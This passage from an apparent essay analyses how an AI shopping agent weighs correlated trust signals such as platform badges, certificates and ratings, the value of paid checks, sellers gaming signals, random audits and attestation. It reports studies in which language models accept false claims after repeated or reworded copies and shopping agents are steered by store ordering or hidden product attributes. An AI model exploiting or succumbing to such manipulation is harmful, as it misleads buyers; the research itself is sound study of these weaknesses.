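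### Three signals or one

Suppose the odds that the charger seller is good are 9 to 1, and the agent finds three favourable signals: the platform's badge, a laboratory's listing and a magazine's recommendation. Each is three times as common among good sellers as among bad ones. If the signals are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, to 243 to 1, and the risk of a bad seller falls from 10 per cent to 0.4. If the laboratory and the magazine merely repeated the platform's judgement, the three signals count as one, the odds rise only to 27 to 1, and the risk is 3.6 per cent, almost nine times as high.

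Independence here means that, among bad sellers, those who have fooled the platform are no more likely than the others to fool the laboratory, and that a similar condition holds among good sellers.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. A standard formula says that k reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, the three signals are worth 1.5. Their combined ratio is then about 3^1.5, or 5.2, and the odds are about 47 to 1. The formula is exact only when errors follow a normal distribution. For yes-or-no reports, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values using reports that are right 65 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones, where the formula gives 1.88.

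Shao and colleagues then tested four commercial models on this task in late October 2026. Each model received six reports, three from each of two sources, and estimated the probability that a hidden answer was 1. The prompt gave the reports' reliability and how strongly they depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.70, almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64 and counted three exact copies as about 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the starting odds.

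Developers often tell models to count each source only once. This instruction reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's errors when the reports were copies but increased them when the reports were independent. It also made the two strongest models worse when independent reports shared a source label, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

A shop page won't show how its signals depend on one another. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method that uses only the reports can always tell copying from independent agreement. For example, three analysts who predict that a firm will default may have studied its accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers, or may all have read the same credit rating report. Bara also ran more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent on invented documents. When software treated the agent's reports as independent, the software's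 uncertainty range contained the truth 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent with 32 reports drawn from the same evidence. Software that merged similar reports did not solve the problem. Its results changed a lot when the wording changed, but barely at all when the number of real sources changed fourfold.

Changes in wording can also sway the models that judge the evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a Gemini Pro model accepted lies about invented people 11 per cent of the time after one report, 59 per cent after three identical copies and 100 per cent after three differently worded ones. The acceptance rate of a smaller model, phi4, rose from 33 per cent after one report to 96 per cent after three copies.

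An agent can look for shared mistakes, since two sources with the same unusual error probably have a common origin. But *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that this clue weakens when the copies are in the majority, presumably because their error then looks like the right answer. The agent also cannot rely on a source's stated origin. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence even when the claim is unauthenticated.

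An agent that can't trace where the signals on a seller's page come from should count them as a single signal, because the seller chose which ones to display. If the signals were independent, the agent would overestimate the risk and might run a check it didn't need.

### What a check is worth

That matters more for larger purchases. If the odds are 27 to 1 that a seller is good, a buyer who would lose the whole price to a bad one has an expected loss of $1.43 on a $40 purchase and $143 on a $4,000 purchase. A $5 check that always identifies bad sellers is therefore worth buying only for the $4,000 purchase. The check breaks even at a purchase price of $140, or $175 if it catches four bad sellers in five.

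Counting one source as three does the most harm between these prices. On a $1,000 purchase, the expected loss is about $36, but an agent that makes this mistake would estimate it at $4.10 and skip the check.

A buyer may lose less than the price with a card refund, or more if the product is dangerous. If one bad charger in 100 starts a fire that does $20,000 of damage, the expected loss on the $40 purchase rises by about $7, and a $5 check that identifies bad chargers becomes worthwhile.

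A check is also worth nothing if its result can't change the decision. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, the buyer's agent pays for evidence only when the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the cost. If the seller's price already reveals what the seller knows, proof of that knowledge has no value. Similarly, the Financial Stability Board says small banks may lack the resources to assess every investment but should assess any holding large enough to affect their results materially.

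### Questions that set the weight

The agent also needs some basis for the ratios. The histories of certificates, badges, ratings and reviews suggest six questions:

1. What did the certifier check? The second "Stripe, Inc" was a real company, and its certificate was accurate. The certificate said nothing about which Stripe a customer wanted.
2. Who paid? Indian rating agencies graded the companies that bought their consulting about 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did.
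3. Can the certifier withdraw the signal, and has anyone tested whether readers notice? Nikon revoked its camera certificates, and more than six months later Adobe's checking tool still reported a valid signature on a forged picture.
4. Is there a public log, and does anyone read it? Logs exposed Symantec, but Fina's false certificates sat in them for eighteen months.
5. What would a fake cost, and what would it earn? Fifteen fake reviews could lift a new charger from 3.8 stars to 4.3 for about $176.
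6. Who else relies on the signal? Many readers may mean that more people watch for fakes, but they also make a successful fake more profitable.

For the four signals on the charger page, the answers are roughly these:

| Question | Website certificate | Platform's badge | Photo's credential | Rating in the markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was checked? | Control of the domain | Company registration and bank account | Identity of the software's maker | Nothing |
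| Who paid? | Donors to Let's Encrypt | The seller, through commission | The software's maker | Nobody |
| Withdrawal tested? | Yes, repeatedly | Only the platform knows | Yes, and some validators missed it | No certifier to withdraw it |
| Public log? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost of a fake | High for another shop's domain | A set of false documents | Low, by photographing a better charger | A minute's typing |
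| Who else relies on it? | Every browser | The platform's shoppers and their agents | Few readers so far | Search engines and some agents |

No formula converts these answers into a likelihood ratio, but the cost of faking a signal limits how high that ratio can be. If at least one bad seller in ten can profitably fake the signal, at least 10 per cent of bad sellers will probably show it. The ratio then can't exceed 10, even if every good seller shows the signal, and however careful the certifier is. If every bad seller can profitably fake it, the ratio can't exceed 1.

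### When every agent uses the same weights

A ratio that is correct today may not last if many agents act on it. Suppose faking a badge costs a seller $5,000 and each extra sale brings $10 in profit. If agents that insist on the badge choose the charger for 10 shoppers, the seller earns $100, so faking the badge isn't worthwhile. If they choose it for 1,000 shoppers, the seller earns $10,000, twice what the fake cost.

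*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models signal senders, such as sellers, as differing in their natural behaviour and their ability to game the signal. As the rewards for a good signal grow, the signal reveals more about the ability to game and less about natural behaviour. Showing the signal to more readers can therefore make it less informative for those who already use it, so each agent that starts relying on a badge may make it slightly less useful to the others.

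Another of their papers, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), asks how much weight a reader should give such a signal. Applied to the charger, an agent estimates a product's quality as a constant plus a weight times its rating, and sellers inflate their ratings in proportion to that weight. If nobody relied on ratings, the data would justify a weight of 1, meaning that one extra point of rating indicated one extra point of quality. Once agents use that weight, sellers inflate and the data justify less. Frankel and Kartik give an example in which weight and data come to agree at 0.7, and the best weight is lower, perhaps 0.6. In a simple case of their model, with quality and gaming ability unrelated, the figures work out as follows:

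| Weight agents give the rating | Weight the resulting data would justify | Average squared error, compared with ignoring the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 87% |

Agents do best here by giving the rating slightly less weight than the data seem to justify, though ignoring it would be much worse. This low weight is hard to sustain because when every agent uses 0.6, the data justify 0.76. Any small developer can then improve its own agent by raising the weight, because its choice alone won't change what sellers do. If every developer does this, they all end up at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik expect competition to produce this result and suggest that government intervention could improve on it. A developer with a large market share has more reason to keep the weight low, because its choice affects how much sellers cheat.

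Heavy reliance can corrupt certifiers as well. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) shows in a model that rules favouring highly rated bonds can make ratings more or less informative. If the advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and inflates its grades.

Higher stakes can make a signal more accurate. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school exam or for admission to top universities. The high-stakes scores predicted students' college outcomes better, although the gap between rich and poor students widened. A badge could improve in the same way if the sellers who worked hardest to get it were also the ones who treated customers best. One-star reviews rose after Amazon sellers stopped buying fake reviews, which suggests that ratings there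 did not improve in this way.

### Secrecy, variety and random audits

Sellers can learn which signals to fake by running an agent themselves, even if its developer keeps the signals' weights secret. In the mock shop, the Overall Pick badge raised a typical product's chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 from 10 to 24 per cent. A seller who ran 200 trials with the badge and 200 without would almost certainly notice the difference. Keeping the weights secret also prevents honest sellers from contesting a mistake and makes it easier for a developer to hide a deal with a seller. Secrecy is more useful for details that change often, such as which purchases the developer will check next.

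When agents rely on different signals, a cheat gains less by faking any one of them. If five groups of agents relied on five different signals, the $5,000 fake in the earlier example would win only 200 sales and earn $2,000. In a market ten times as large, it would earn $20,000 and again be worth making. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that using varied algorithms gives better information, provided that each is about as good as the single algorithm they replace, so variety is a weak reason to use a worse agent.

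Variety may also be hard to achieve. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) quotes Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, on the danger that investors will herd because they get the same signal from one base model. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites coordination games in which people learned to choose differently when this was rewarded, while language models' choices stayed as similar as before. In the study's own simulated market, however, the models' initial agreement could break down because prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. A rating that quickly reflects bad deliveries can lead agents to stop herding even if they all run on the same model. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest that a platform could also delay showing agents what others have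 chosen and reward those who bring different information.

Random audits have the best evidence behind them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, often for less than it cost to measure the pollution, and 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the factories could not choose them, and a technical agency repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

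False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Because the researchers tested the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much the random visits would have achieved without the new payment system.

Copies of an agent could run similar audits together. A $200 laboratory test is too expensive for one $40 charger, but if 1,000 users buy the same model, the test costs each of them 20 cents, against an expected loss of $1.43. The developer would have to buy the test samples anonymously and at random, because a seller who recognised the tester would send a good one. Anyone who corrupted the shared result would also fool all 1,000 agents.

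### Who should set the weights

The developer can compare outcomes across many users and correct every copy of the agent at once, but it may accept money from sellers. A platform knows more about its sellers, but it has its own interests in the sale. *CAVEAT* (2026) put shopping agents in simulated stores whose owners' interests conflicted with the buyers'. When the store did nothing but list its preferred products first, the agents made the best purchase only 75 per cent of the time, although they could have re-sorted the results. *Who Are We Recommending To* (2026) points out that when agents do the shopping, paid influence can be built into the machine-readable attributes that describe a product, where the user may never see it.

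Users bear the loss and know how much a purchase matters to them, but few could estimate a likelihood ratio. They can instead set a spending limit, say how much risk they accept, and decide when the agent must ask first.

Regulators have tried setting the weights themselves, most clearly by basing capital requirements on bond ratings. The Financial Stability Board (2010) warned that this official "seal of approval" had weakened investors' own ability to assess credit. According to Investment Executive, a trade publication, a later review by the Board found that the United States had gone furthest in removing ratings from its rules and that most countries outside the EU were slower. But American insurance regulators still convert ratings into capital requirements.

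The Board's other suggestions would suit AI agents better than fixed weights. It proposed that large banks assess every big exposure themselves, that supervisors limit the share of a portfolio that relies only on ratings, and that firms disclose how much they rely on them. A comparable rule for agents could limit how much an agent spends based on one signal and require developers to disclose payments from sellers. Developers would set the ratios, which they can revise within days, and users would set the limits. Outside testers would still need the platforms' data on returns to judge whether a developer's ratios were good.

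### Attested prices and paid facts

Two proposals from 2026 would give agents better evidence to weigh. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* considers a seller's pricing agent that commits to a rule, such as leaving the buyer 20 per cent of an item's estimated value. The seller then attaches an attestation, a cryptographic or hardware-backed proof that the promised program set the price.

The main benefit of attestation is that both sides can adopt gentler policies. If buyers can't verify the seller's rule, the seller gains less from keeping to it and leaves its agent free to charge more, so buyers tell their agents to demand a larger saving. In the paper's numerical example, the shift to gentler policies under attestation raises the seller's payoff from 0.85 to 1.10, before subtracting the cost of the proof.

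A proof covers only the claim it proves. Suppose the seller's agent values a charger at $50, the buyer's agent values it at $45, and both follow a rule of taking 20 per cent off. The seller asks for $40 and the buyer's limit is $36, so no sale takes place even though both followed the rule honestly. The proof also has to cover the program's authority, the data it used and its execution. If each part covers 90 per cent of what matters, together they cover about 73 per cent, and none of them shows whether the charger is safe.

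Attestation is formally a subject-pays arrangement, because the seller chooses whether to buy the proof and pays for it. The verification itself is hard to corrupt because it is a computation, so a seller can't shop for a lenient verifier as it could for a lenient rating analyst. But the seller still chooses which rule to prove, and somebody has to vouch that the input data are genuine. A company that sold that service to sellers would have the same incentives as a rating agency. The paper finds that sellers may buy too little proof, because buyers get part of the benefit, or too much, when the proof mainly helps to justify a high price.

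In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) propose that the buyer pay instead. The buyer's agent would purchase verified facts one at a time, for a fraction of a penny or more each, and stop when the next fact was worth less than its price. For a used car under £9,000, it might pay £0.25 for a summary of the service history, £1.50 for fuller records and a small fee to check for theft or unpaid finance. It would spend £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looked good. For a £15 to £35 engine belt, it would spend a few pence to confirm that the part fits and check the supplier's record of returns. These prices are illustrative, and nobody has tested the market. Ventirozos and Shardlow leave collusion and fake reviewers to later work and warn that large sellers may find it easier to afford proof.

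Whether this avoids subject-pays depends on who receives the money. A vehicle registry that charges the buyer for a theft check earns the same whatever the answer is, and has no stake in the sale. A seller, however, decides which facts to offer, and the proposal lets it charge more for data that reliably lead to a purchase, so it earns money from a flattering certificate through both the data and the sale. If the seller also paid the laboratory that issued the certificate, the buyer's five pence would not make the laboratory stricter. The seller can also infer how serious a buyer is when the buyer pays for facts, and could use this to raise the price.

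Another weakness of selling facts to buyers is that buyers can share them. Copies of an AI agent could do this even more easily than investors with photocopiers. Vendors who sold each fact only once would have to charge far more for it or, as the rating agencies did, charge the party they were judging.
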